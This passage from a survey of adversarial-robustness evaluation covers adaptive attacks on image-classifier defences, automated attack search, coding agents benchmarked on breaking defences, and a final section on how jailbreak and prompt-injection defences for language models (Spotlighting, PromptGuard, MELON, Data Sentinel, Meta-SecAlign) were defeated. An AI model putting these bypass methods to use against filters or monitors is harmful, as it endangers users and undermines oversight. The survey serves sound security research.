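$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + \delta_j) - L(x - \delta_j)}{2\sigma^2}\,\delta_j,$$

where each $\delta_j$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Every pair of noisy pictures moves the estimate towards whichever has the higher loss. Tramèr and colleagues used a standard deviation of 8/255, as large as the whole permitted change, and 20,000 noisy pictures for each of 100 steps.

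The attack reduced a normally trained network's accuracy from 13.1% to 0%, and an adversarially trained network's from 50.0% to 0.16%. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network with ordinary ReLUs had kept 43.6% accuracy, so the defence had probably destroyed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training provides.

AutoAttack's 18.50% was measured on a different network with the same defence, so its difference from 0.16% only roughly measures what adaptation added. Some of the difference also comes from more computation. The adapted attack evaluated the network two million times per picture, while AutoAttack allows Square Attack 5,000 queries.

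### ME-Net

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats the picture as a table of numbers and fills the gaps left by the deleted pixels by finding a simple table that fits the remaining ones. This is possible because pictures have regular structure. For most CIFAR-10 pictures, fewer than five basic patterns capture 90% of the content, in a mathematical sense. Yang and colleagues expected the deletion to destroy an attacker's carefully arranged changes but keep the main shapes.

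The reconstruction is non-differentiable, so they used BPDA with an identity replacement as their main white-box test. They also designed two attacks of their own, which did worse than this one. Tramèr and colleagues took that as a sign that the two attacks didn't suit the defence. They also noticed that the BPDA attack followed a single random mask at each step, so they averaged over 40 masks:

| Attack on ME-Net | Standard training | Adversarial training |
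|---|---|---|
| PGD with BPDA, 200 steps | 35% | 50% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over 40 masks | 15% | 32% |

The same type of network kept over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net had again weakened it. This is probably because the developers had trained the ME-Net version on adversarial examples from the weaker attack.

Tramèr and colleagues then tried to improve the attack by computing exact gradients through the deletion of pixels and using BPDA only for the reconstruction, but this attack was slightly weaker. They checked whether the preprocessor returned something close to the original and found that this version barely filled the gaps. They also attacked the classifier without the preprocessor and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made the classifier itself somewhat robust, so they doubted that an attack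 on the full defence could reduce accuracy much below 15%.

AutoAttack did almost as well here. Using its version for random defences, Croce and Hein measured 18.2% with standard training and 26.3% with adversarial training. The second figure is lower than the experts' 32%, although the two teams may have tested different versions of ME-Net.

### The Odds are Odd

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) introduced the detector that adds noise to a picture and rejects it if the predicted class loses too much of its lead. On the paper's largest CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD's adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 0.2% of unaltered pictures.

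They also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. They used a method from Carlini and Wagner's attack on an earlier detector, averaging the loss over 100 noisy copies of the picture. This worked better than the other methods they had tried, including computing gradients through their own test. The detector still caught 71.4% of the attacks. Averaging doesn't stop the wrong class's lead from growing abnormally large.

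Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a different goal. They picked an unaltered picture $x_t$ from another class and searched for a permitted change that gave the original picture almost the same logits, by minimising

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2.$$

Suppose an ordinary dog picture has logits of 1 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and −1 for "ship". PGD might turn a cat picture into one with logits of −8, 12 and 0. This picture is classified as "dog", but with a lead of 12 instead of 5, and the squared distance between its logits and the ordinary dog picture's is 81 + 36 + 1 = 118. An altered cat picture with logits of 1.2, 5.8 and −0.9 is also classified as "dog", but its squared distance is 0.09 and its lead is 4.6, close to the ordinary picture's 5.

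With this loss, the detector caught 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version that uses ten types of noise. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the new loss over noise, which hadn't worked with the earlier loss, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found nearly the same attack. They copied the average logits of a whole class, with and without noise. With thresholds that wrongly reject 5% of unaltered pictures, the detector caught at most 2.2% of these attacks, compared with 49% to 88% when the attack only averaged over noise. They then trained a new detector on these attacks. It caught 62.7% of them, but an attack aimed at the new detector cut this to 1.7%. After repeated rounds of retraining, the final detector caught only 2.9% of attacks, less than the share of unaltered pictures it rejects.

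### Could one of these attacks have broken all three defences?

The table puts the results together. A dash means that there is no figure for that combination:

| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, DenseNet-121 | 52.4% | 18.50% | – |
| k-Winners-Take-All, ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 50.0% | – | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, standard training | 40.8% | 18.2% | 15% |
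| ME-Net, adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% | 32% |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | – | 0% of attacks detected |

Tramèr and colleagues didn't try each attack on the other two defences, but the way the defences work suggests what would have happened.

The noise detector's classifier already has usable gradients, so there is no need to compare losses at thousands of nearby pictures. With the usual loss, the attack would still give the wrong class too large a lead. Against ME-Net, the comparisons might work in principle, because a large enough sample also averages out the random masks. But one version of ME-Net takes about a second to evaluate a picture, so an attack using two million evaluations would take about 23 days for each picture attacked.

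The attack on ME-Net would fail against k-Winners-Take-All. That network makes no random choices, so averaging 40 gradients at the same picture gives the same result as computing one. Its jumps occur in every layer, and it has no preprocessor that the attack could treat as the identity. Roth and colleagues had already shown that averaging the usual loss isn't enough against the noise detector.

Copying the logits of an ordinary picture changes only the attack's goal. On k-Winners-Take-All, the new loss would jump just as the old one did. On ME-Net, its gradient would still depend on the random mask and would still have to pass back through the reconstruction.

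All three successful attacks use averaging, but they average over different things (nearby pictures, masks and noise), and someone has to work out which one matters for each defence. An attack that combined all three repairs might break all three defences, but it would be very slow.

### The developers' own adaptive attacks

According to Tramèr and colleagues, nearly all thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third of the defences examined in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Their accounts of the individual defences suggest a lower count, because they describe three of the papers, and a fourth in the conference version, as having no explicit adaptive evaluation.

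Developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, as with ME-Net and the noise detector. An attack adapted to one defence is a fixed procedure when reused on another. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers on broken defences encouraged this reuse by showing only the final attack, and they ask readers not to treat the attacks in their paper as templates.

The developers already had the tools they needed but lacked the right diagnosis, which takes time and experience with failed attacks. The amount of computation varies widely. Breaking the defence that mixes pictures took one run of 50 PGD steps, while breaking k-Winners-Take-All took millions of evaluations. Sometimes the defence itself takes too long to train. Tramèr and colleagues did not test ME-Net's slower version with adversarial training because training it would have taken about ten years on a single processor.

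Developers who find a strong attack on their own defence lose the result their paper was meant to report, so they have little reason to keep searching after their attacks fail, whereas outsiders have a strong reason to continue. This is true even when developers act in good faith. Roth and colleagues tried several attacks and reported the strongest, and Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that one of the thirteen defences, which used a separate detector for each class, would resist their attacks because its developers seemed to have done everything right. Developers also have the harder task. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while its developers have to show that no attack can succeed.

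### Can adaptation be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", and that no automated tool, however sophisticated, will ever evaluate defences comprehensively. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a fixed attack is not enough. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and attacks borrowed from earlier work repeatedly failed.

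The wider claim is a prediction about tools that did not exist in 2020. The study didn't test a program that examines a defence and chooses an attack to suit it, but some of its findings suggest that such a program could do much of the adaptation. The successful attacks combined a limited number of known techniques, and two teams independently arrived at almost the same attack on the noise detector. A program could try different losses, replacements and kinds of averaging and keep whatever works best.

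The informal no-free-lunch theorem says that for any attack program fixed in advance, someone can build a weak defence that it fails to break. This also applies to an expert who always follows the same procedure, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a program could replace an expert. Experts have an advantage when they can notice something unexpected and change the procedure, as Tramèr and colleagues did when two similar losses gave very different results. They didn't measure how often this is necessary, and researchers began testing automated searches the following year.

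## Can the adaptation itself be automated?

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence. A program could instead try many changes to an attack on a new defence and return the version that works best. Its developers would still fix the procedure in advance, but the attack would differ from one defence to the next. The resulting attack would arguably count as adaptive under Athalye and colleagues' definition, because the program builds it after the defence is complete and with full access to the defence.

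### Building an attack from known parts

Chengyuan Yao and colleagues wrote such a program for *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They went through the attacks that experts had designed by hand and found that the same techniques kept returning in different combinations. They sorted these techniques into three groups, from which the program can choose:

| Group | Choices |
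|---|---|
| Attacks and settings | Eight attacks, including PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB, Square Attack and NES, with their numbers of steps, random starts, repeats and gradients to average (EOT) |
| Network changes | Removing a layer, or applying BPDA to it with one of three replacements |
| Losses | Five losses, including cross-entropy, DLR and one that copies the logits of an ordinary picture |

NES estimates a gradient by comparing the loss at many noisy copies of a picture, as Tramèr and colleagues did against k-Winners-Take-All. The program can choose from 27 versions of the loss alone, because it can use each loss to push the picture away from the correct class, towards a chosen wrong class, or both, and can usually compute it from either logits or probabilities.

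Yao and colleagues kept old and weak attacks in the list. They preferred to use the program to test which attacks work, and a weak attack can sometimes evade a detector that catches stronger ones.

### How the search works

The program first looks for a surrogate model, a changed version of the network that is easier to attack than the original. It tries BPDA wherever it applies, then tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size. It compares the candidates by running Auto-PGD on them with the cross-entropy loss. The program uses the surrogate only to compute pictures and always checks them on the complete defence. If a removed layer protects the classifier, the pictures fail this check, so removing the layer does not help the attack.

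Trying several replacements is worthwhile because the best one depends on the defence. These are the accuracies that Auto-PGD left on two defences with each BPDA replacement:

| Defence | Identity | One small layer | Two small layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 18.5% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| JPEG compression | 9.6% | 10.3% | 14.9% |

The small layers learn to imitate the part they replace. Thermometer encoding outputs rows of ones and zeros, which take two layers to imitate well. JPEG compression returns a picture much like the original, so the identity function is a good replacement. The learned layers do worse than the identity function here because they overfit to their limited training data.

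Next, the program builds a sequence of three attacks. It chooses the first by its success on the whole test set, the second by its success on the pictures that survived the first, and the third by its success on those that survived both. AutoAE also adds attacks greedily, but it builds each ensemble once and reuses it, whereas this search starts again for every defence.

For each place in the sequence, the program tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss. A statistical model proposes new combinations based on the scores of the earlier ones. Running all 64 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would mean 640,000 attacks on single pictures. The program avoids this with successive halving, which tests many candidates on a few pictures and only the best of them on more:

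| Round | Candidates | Pictures for each | Attacks on single pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |

The program adds the best candidate after the third round to the sequence. Choosing it takes 11,200 attacks on single pictures. With only 100 pictures, two candidates often break the same number, so the score also includes a small term based on the cross-entropy loss to separate them. The program drops any candidate that exceeds a time limit, which Yao and colleagues set between half a second and three seconds per picture in most tests.

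### One defence from start to finish

The search gained most on a detector that David Stutz and colleagues published in 2020. Their defence rejects a picture if the classifier isn't confident enough in its answer, so an attacker has to make the classifier both wrong and confident. The table shows why the choice of loss matters. Its probabilities are invented, "cat" is the correct class, and the detector accepts a picture if the highest probability is at least 0.5:

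| Picture | Cat | Dog | Ship | Cross-entropy | Hinge loss | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.20 | 0.06 | Rejects |
| B | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 0.34 | Accepts |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses picture A, which the detector rejects. An attack that maximises the hinge loss, which is the highest probability given to any wrong class minus the probability given to the correct class, chooses picture B, which the detector accepts.

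AutoAttack left this defence with an accuracy of 77.64%. For detectors, Yao and colleagues count errors only among pictures the detector accepts. The search made no change to the network. It chose Square Attack with the untargeted DLR loss, then Square Attack with the targeted DLR loss, and finally Auto-PGD with the hinge loss on probabilities. Together, they reduced accuracy to 39.54%.

Stutz and colleagues' own adaptive attack had done slightly better, leaving 36.9%, or 31.6% when they added black-box attacks. The search beat these results only when Yao and colleagues used it to build a sequence of eight attacks, which left 26.87%. Finding that sequence took 11 hours on one graphics processor, and running it took more than three hours.

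None of the attacks in the list accounts for a detector. The program adapts to one only by keeping the candidates whose pictures happen to get past it. That worked here because the hinge loss on probabilities resembles the objective of Stutz and colleagues' attack, although the program had no information about that attack.

### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defences for CIFAR-10. On ten of them, it left accuracies 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, and on the other fourteen the two were about equally strong. These are some of the results:

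| Defence | Limit | AutoAttack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues' detector, eight attacks | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained, long time limit | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| JPEG compression and a layer that distorts the logits | 8/255 | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| Random rotation of the picture | 8/255 | 22.29% | 13.45% |
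| Step-counting detector | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 4/255 | 44.78% | 44.69% |
| Adversarial training from RobustBench | 8/255 | 60.04% | 60.01% |

Yao and colleagues made the comparison fairer to AutoAttack by adding BPDA to it for defences with non-differentiable parts and using AutoAttack's version for randomised defences where appropriate. An evaluator who ran the standard software would have seen larger gaps on some defences.

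In the fourth row, the layers the developers added gave almost no protection. The same network without them had an accuracy of about 5.2%, and the search brought the defended network down to that figure by removing both layers when it computed gradients.

The two largest gains came from runs with extra computing time. With the usual time limit, accuracy on the k-Winners-Take-All network in the second row fell only to 63.56%. It fell to 17.70% when the program could spend 30 seconds on each picture, which was enough for NES to work. The search then took 26 hours and the attack took 38, compared with less than three hours for AutoAttack.

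On five leading RobustBench models, all adversarially trained, the search never gained more than 0.08 points, and every attack it found was a variation of Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD was also the attack it selected most often overall, usually with the hinge or DLR loss instead of cross-entropy. Much of the automatic adaptation was therefore finding the right loss, settings and network for Auto-PGD.

Yao and colleagues report that the finished attack typically ran twice as fast as AutoAttack on the fourteen defences without a large gain. That figure excludes the time spent searching for the attack. When this time is included, the program took longer than AutoAttack on all 24 defences.

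A longer list of techniques doesn't have to slow the search much. When Yao and colleagues made the list four times as large by adding useless random attacks and losses, the average accuracy of eight defences under attack rose from 9.96% to 10.30%. Trying 96 combinations instead of 64 brought it back to 9.97%. Under AutoAttack, the same defences averaged 12.87%.

### What the search cannot invent

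To find out what the program does when the best technique is missing, Yao and colleagues compared it with expert attacks that were not in its list. Two of these came from Tramèr and colleagues' study:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Search | Expert attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Step-counting detector | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

For the first, they removed NES from the list, and the program used Square Attack with three different losses instead. For the second, the list contains nothing like Tramèr and colleagues' search along the line between two pictures, but the program found that ordinary PGD worked fairly well with a loss that only lowers the correct class's score. This loss makes the attack weak, so it doesn't produce the overconfident answers that would have alerted the detector. In both cases the search closed just over half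 the gap between AutoAttack and the experts.

The program can only recombine what people have put into the list. It can't write a loss with a term for a particular detector, and it wouldn't investigate a suspicious number, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the step-counting detector. Yao and colleagues say that the list is incomplete and that experts must still design new kinds of attack. They see the program as replacing the tedious trial and error that follows.

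The rounding layer that defeats AutoAttack would probably not defeat this search, because the program tries removing or replacing each layer early on. But a developer who knew the list could hide the gradient in a layer that the program can't remove, because its input and output have different sizes, and that none of the three replacements imitates well. The informal no-free-lunch theorem therefore applies to this program too, although the program is harder to defeat than AutoAttack.

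### Learning where to start

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) automated a much smaller part of the adaptation. Its tool has almost the same name as Yao and colleagues' (both teams shorten it to A³), but it keeps the same loss and never changes the network. It learns where to start the attack on each model and which pictures to stop attacking.

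The starting points build on an existing method, which gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1 and moves the picture for a few steps to raise the weighted sum of the logits. Weights of −0.5 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship" would lower the cat score and raise the dog score before the main attack begins. Liu and colleagues looked at the weights that had led to adversarial examples on 11 models and found that, for each model, these weights tended to have certain signs. On some models, successful attacks tended to start by *raising* the correct class's score. Liu and colleagues suspect that these models mask their gradients.

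Their attack therefore uses random weights in its first run and records which ones succeeded. For later runs, it draws the correct class's weight mostly from the side that worked, and does something similar for one other class. To check that the signs matter, they also tried the opposite ones:

| Model | Opposite signs | Random | Learned signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA (adversarial training) | 57.47% | 57.36% | 57.26% |
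| Adversarial interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |

On the second model, Auto-PGD had done worse than PGD with a huge step. A good starting point matters far more for this model than for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

The other change is to skip the hardest pictures. Most attacks spend the same number of iterations on every surviving picture, including those they will never break. Before each new run, this one sorts the pictures by loss and leaves out those with the lowest, starting with a tenth of them in the second run and two tenths in the third, and eventually reaching 97%. The remaining pictures get more iterations. Pictures left out count as robust, so the result is still an upper limit on robust accuracy.

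On nearly 50 models, the attack always lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, by about 0.1 percentage points on average. It needed roughly a tenth as many network evaluations and less than a fifth as many gradient computations. It also won a 2021 competition against 1,680 other teams. This extra drop in accuracy is tiny, but an evaluator who tests many similar models would save a lot of computing time.

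### Learning how to step

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, trained a small neural network to choose the direction of each step, which in PGD is the sign of the gradient:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(x^t + \alpha_t\, g_t\right), \qquad (g_t, h_{t+1}) = m_\phi\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y),\ h_t\right)$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction, $h_t$ is a memory of the earlier steps, and $\phi$ is the weights of the network $m$. The memory lets the network detect, for example, that a gradient keeps changing sign. The network has only two layers of 20 units each, because it processes every pixel value separately.

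Training rewards the network for raising the classifier's loss during the run, with a small penalty for deviating from PGD's direction. Without the penalty, the network learned more slowly and ended up weaker.

A network trained on one defence might learn habits that fail on another. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by training on four defences at once. In each round, they computed a change to the weights that helped against three of the defences, then checked whether the changed weights also helped against the fourth. If $J$ measures success, $A$ is the group of three and $B$ the fourth, they maximised

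$$J(\phi; A) + J\left(\phi + \beta\,\nabla_\phi J(\phi; A);\ B\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the trial change. They call the result MAMA. Once training ends, its weights never change, so MAMA is a fixed attack like Auto-PGD, except that a computer worked out its update rule.

On 12 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, MAMA lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.40 points more than AutoAttack did, with about a quarter of the computation. MAMA had trained on four of these models. Part of its gain came from using varied starting points, an approach Liu and colleagues later built on. An attack with the same starting points but PGD's usual direction came within 0.18 points of MAMA on every model.

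Yang and colleagues also adapted the update rule to each defence by training a separate network for each of the twelve models. This changed the results by at most 0.03 points. When a defence leaves the gradients informative, adapting how the attack follows them seems to gain almost nothing. Neither this study nor Liu and colleagues' covers detectors or non-differentiable parts, where AutoAttack's errors are largest.

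### Agents that read the code

A language model that can run programs can read a defence's code, write an attack, run it and revise it, so it isn't restricted to a list of techniques. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for such agents, *AutoAdvExBench*. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both this benchmark and the 2020 study which concluded that adaptation can't be automated.

They started with 612,495 research papers and used two automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe defences. They then narrowed these down by hand to 211 sufficiently different defences with published code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 implementations from a Google course on evaluating robustness, whose creators had rewritten published defences to be as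 easy to understand as possible.

The agent receives the code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered versions of them. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. For example, if a defence classifies 90% of the originals correctly, the agent has to bring its accuracy on the altered pictures below 45%.

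This definition is convenient, but it doesn't always separate good attacks from bad ones. An agent that reduces a defence's accuracy to 40% succeeds even if an expert could reduce it to 0%. But one adversarially trained model in Yang and colleagues' tests has an accuracy of 88.25% on unaltered pictures, and the strongest attack only reduced this to 59.98%. No known attack brings that model's accuracy near half, so an agent would fail even if it matched the best experts. Carlini and colleagues included only a few defences based on adversarial training, which limits the problem, but a perfect agent might still score below 100%.

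General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then wrote an agent that works through four stages, modelled on how a person would proceed. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations got through each stage when the agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model for this task in the first version of the study:

| Stage | Completed | Usual reason for failure |
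|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture and get class probabilities | 31 | The code changes the picture in ways that are hard to convert into standard operations |
| Make this computation differentiable | 22 | A part has no obvious smooth replacement |
| Take one step along the gradient | 13 | The gradient exists but doesn't lead towards adversarial examples |
| Extend this to many steps (PGD) | 11 | The agent doesn't find a way round the masked gradients |

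Half of the 40 failures happened in the first stage, before the agent had attacked anything. The failures in the third stage are more like the mistakes human evaluators make. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable part with a made-up gradient, the sum of the picture's pixel values. The software then computed a gradient without raising an error, but that gradient was unrelated to the defence.

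None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. On the other 35 defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 31%.

Messy code also seems to have caused much of the difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke 18 of the 24 teaching implementations (75%), but only about 13% of the real ones. When Carlini and colleagues gave the agent a published attack on the same defence, its success rate barely improved.

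The results improved within months. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, as published at the ICML conference that July, added newer agents:

| Version of the study | Agent | Real implementations | Teaching implementations |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| July 2025 | Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

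These figures describe the agents of 2025 and probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed white-box attacks on language models that beat every one of more than 30 existing methods. Their task differed from AutoAdvExBench because they were improving an attack against a clear score and didn't have to get old research code working. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, which also covered language models, coding assistants did read the defences' code and wrote attacks to suit them.

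### How much of the 2020 claim is left?

Adaptive attacks can be automated, at least for some defences. Yao and colleagues' program built attacks on previously unseen defences, and on ten of them its attacks were much stronger than AutoAttack. With enough time, it also beat an adaptive attack designed by a defence's own developers.

It automated only the choice among known techniques. People had invented those techniques, some of them for the study that made the claim, and had decided which to include. Nasr and colleagues observe that algorithms needing little computation, such as PGD, break image defences far more reliably than a human could. This is true of the search for an altered picture, which nobody does by hand, but people still had to decide what the algorithm should search for. On the two defences where the experts' technique was missing from the list, the experts' attacks remained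 stronger.

Agents could also take over this part, because they can write a loss or a replacement that isn't on any list. The 2025 results don't show that agents can do this reliably, but they aren't strong evidence against it either. Many of the failures came from old or awkward code, and the best success rate on real defences rose from 21% to 30% between two versions of the same study.

Tramèr and colleagues also predicted that no automated tool will ever evaluate defences comprehensively. This is harder to refute, because a comprehensive evaluation would have to find every weakness, and human experts can't promise that either. It would be more useful to know whether a tool finds as much as a good expert does. A proper test needs defences that nobody has broken yet, so that the tool can't draw on a published attack. Researchers keep proposing new defences, and Carlini and colleagues suggest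 using them for later versions of the benchmark.

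## Does one attack work against different defences of language models?

In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Injections are especially dangerous for agents, which are models that can act by calling tools, because a hidden instruction might make an agent forward private emails.

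Developers have proposed many defences against both. Evaluators again have to decide whether one attack can test them all, and text makes that harder.

### What changes when the input is text

An image attack can follow the gradient in small steps, such as raising a pixel value by 1/255. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), with nothing halfway between two tokens. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, so an attack can compute a gradient for those numbers, but following it rarely leads to a real token. The attack has to pick replacement tokens that lie roughly in the gradient's direction and test them.

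GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the best-known attack of this kind, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise only 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries in total, whereas Auto-PGD runs for 100 iterations in AutoAttack. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable and generally recommend methods that rewrite the text directly.

Attacks on language models usually have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, because attackers may write anything in the part of the input they control. Evaluators report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, so a high number means a weak defence.

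It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but deciding whether a language model's reply is harmful takes judgement. Evaluators often leave this to another model, which an attack can also fool. In one of Nasr and colleagues' runs, the attack raised its score by exploiting a known bias of language models, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

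Success is clearer for many injections, since the agent either sent the email or didn't. But an all-or-nothing result doesn't show whether an attack is getting closer to succeeding. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, first used another model to rate failed attempts on Google's Gemini models, but that model had difficulty ranking them. For one of their attacks, they instead counted the edits needed to turn Gemini's response into the tool call the attacker wanted. The choice of measure matters, like the choice of loss in Auto-PGD, because it guides the attack's search.

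### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences in October 2025. Each attack repeats the same loop of proposing texts, scoring the results, keeping the best and using them to propose new ones. The four kinds differ in where the proposals come from:

- **Gradients.** The attack is GCG.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes texts, and training adjusts its weights to favour proposals that score well.
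- **Search.** A language model with fixed weights rewrites promising earlier attempts.
- **Humans.** More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows which attacks they used on each defence and how often the automated ones succeeded:

| Type of defence | Defence | Attacks used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search, humans | Above 95% |
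| | RPO | Reinforcement learning, gradients | 98% and 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | Search, humans | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search, humans | 90% to 94% |
| | PIGuard | Search, humans | 71% |
| Information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
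| | MELON | Search, humans | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching with static attacks from a standard benchmark and measured success rates as low as 1%. The lowest rate was for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model its developers had already trained to resist injections. The search attack succeeded 99% of the time on the same combination.

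### One method or twelve adaptations?

The search attack covered eight of the twelve defences, and Nasr and colleagues didn't tune its settings for each one. These are some of its results on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The number of queries is the median for the cases in which it succeeded:

| Defence | Gemini, static attack | Gemini, search | Queries | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
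| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

The two prompting defences hardly slowed the search on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues also saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without such defences. An attack needs little adapting when a defence has almost no effect. But the results depend heavily on the model, and Spotlighting gave GPT-5 Mini noticeable protection.

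Other parts of the work were specific to each defence. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed, and for reinforcement learning they wrote a scoring rule to suit the defence. Data Sentinel, for example, has a second model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. The score for this defence therefore included a term for the second model, much as an expert attacking an image classifier would add a term for a detector to the loss. The attacking model also received the section of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works. For filters, the search received the verdict and confidence after each attempt.

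These are therefore adaptive attacks by Athalye and colleagues' definition. The overall method is general but builds a different attack for each defence, as Yao and colleagues' search program does for image defences. People still had to choose the kind of attack and define success, but a language model did most of the remaining adaptation.

Attacks on MELON give some idea of how much it helps to know the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call again. On one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without an explanation of MELON and 95% with one. Even without the explanation, the search tested its texts on the defended system and used the results to guide later attempts, so the 76% isn't the success rate of an unadapted text.

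The human competitors didn't know whether a defence was present. Humans and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. The comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, succeeding in 75%, and the other two did worse.

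Automated attackers also find different attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had three language models attack others in 21 scenarios. Together, the three found up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best one alone. Combining attackers helped much more here than combining AutoAttack's attacks did on most image classifiers. The attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds to respond to earlier failures. Part of this increase may come from having 15 chances instead of one, as with defences that make random choices.

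Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences but left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted data. Injected text can't change such a plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems suit fewer tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

### An algorithm that worked on a new defence

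The best evidence for a reusable attack comes from *Claudini*, in which coding agents developed attack algorithms by repeatedly changing and testing existing ones. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, worked with three small models that had nothing to do with the later test. The task was to find 15 tokens that would make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. If $x$ is the attacker's text and $t_1, \dots, t_T$ are the desired output tokens, the loss is

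$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

If two output tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. The loss approaches zero as the model becomes certain to produce the desired output, so this attack lowers its loss, whereas Auto-PGD raises it. Random targets have no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so the algorithm has to be good at the search itself.

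*Claudini* then tested the finished algorithm on Meta-SecAlign-70B, using prompt injection to try to make the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The algorithm succeeded in all 50 test cases, although it had been developed on other models and not for prompt injection. The best earlier method succeeded in 82% of cases, even after its settings were tuned automatically.

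The attack on Meta-SecAlign used the same algorithm to find new attack text. The algorithm still had full access to the model, which it used to compute gradients and search for tokens that worked there. Auto-PGD is reusable in the same way. We can't tell from the 100% result whether tokens found on one model would work on another.

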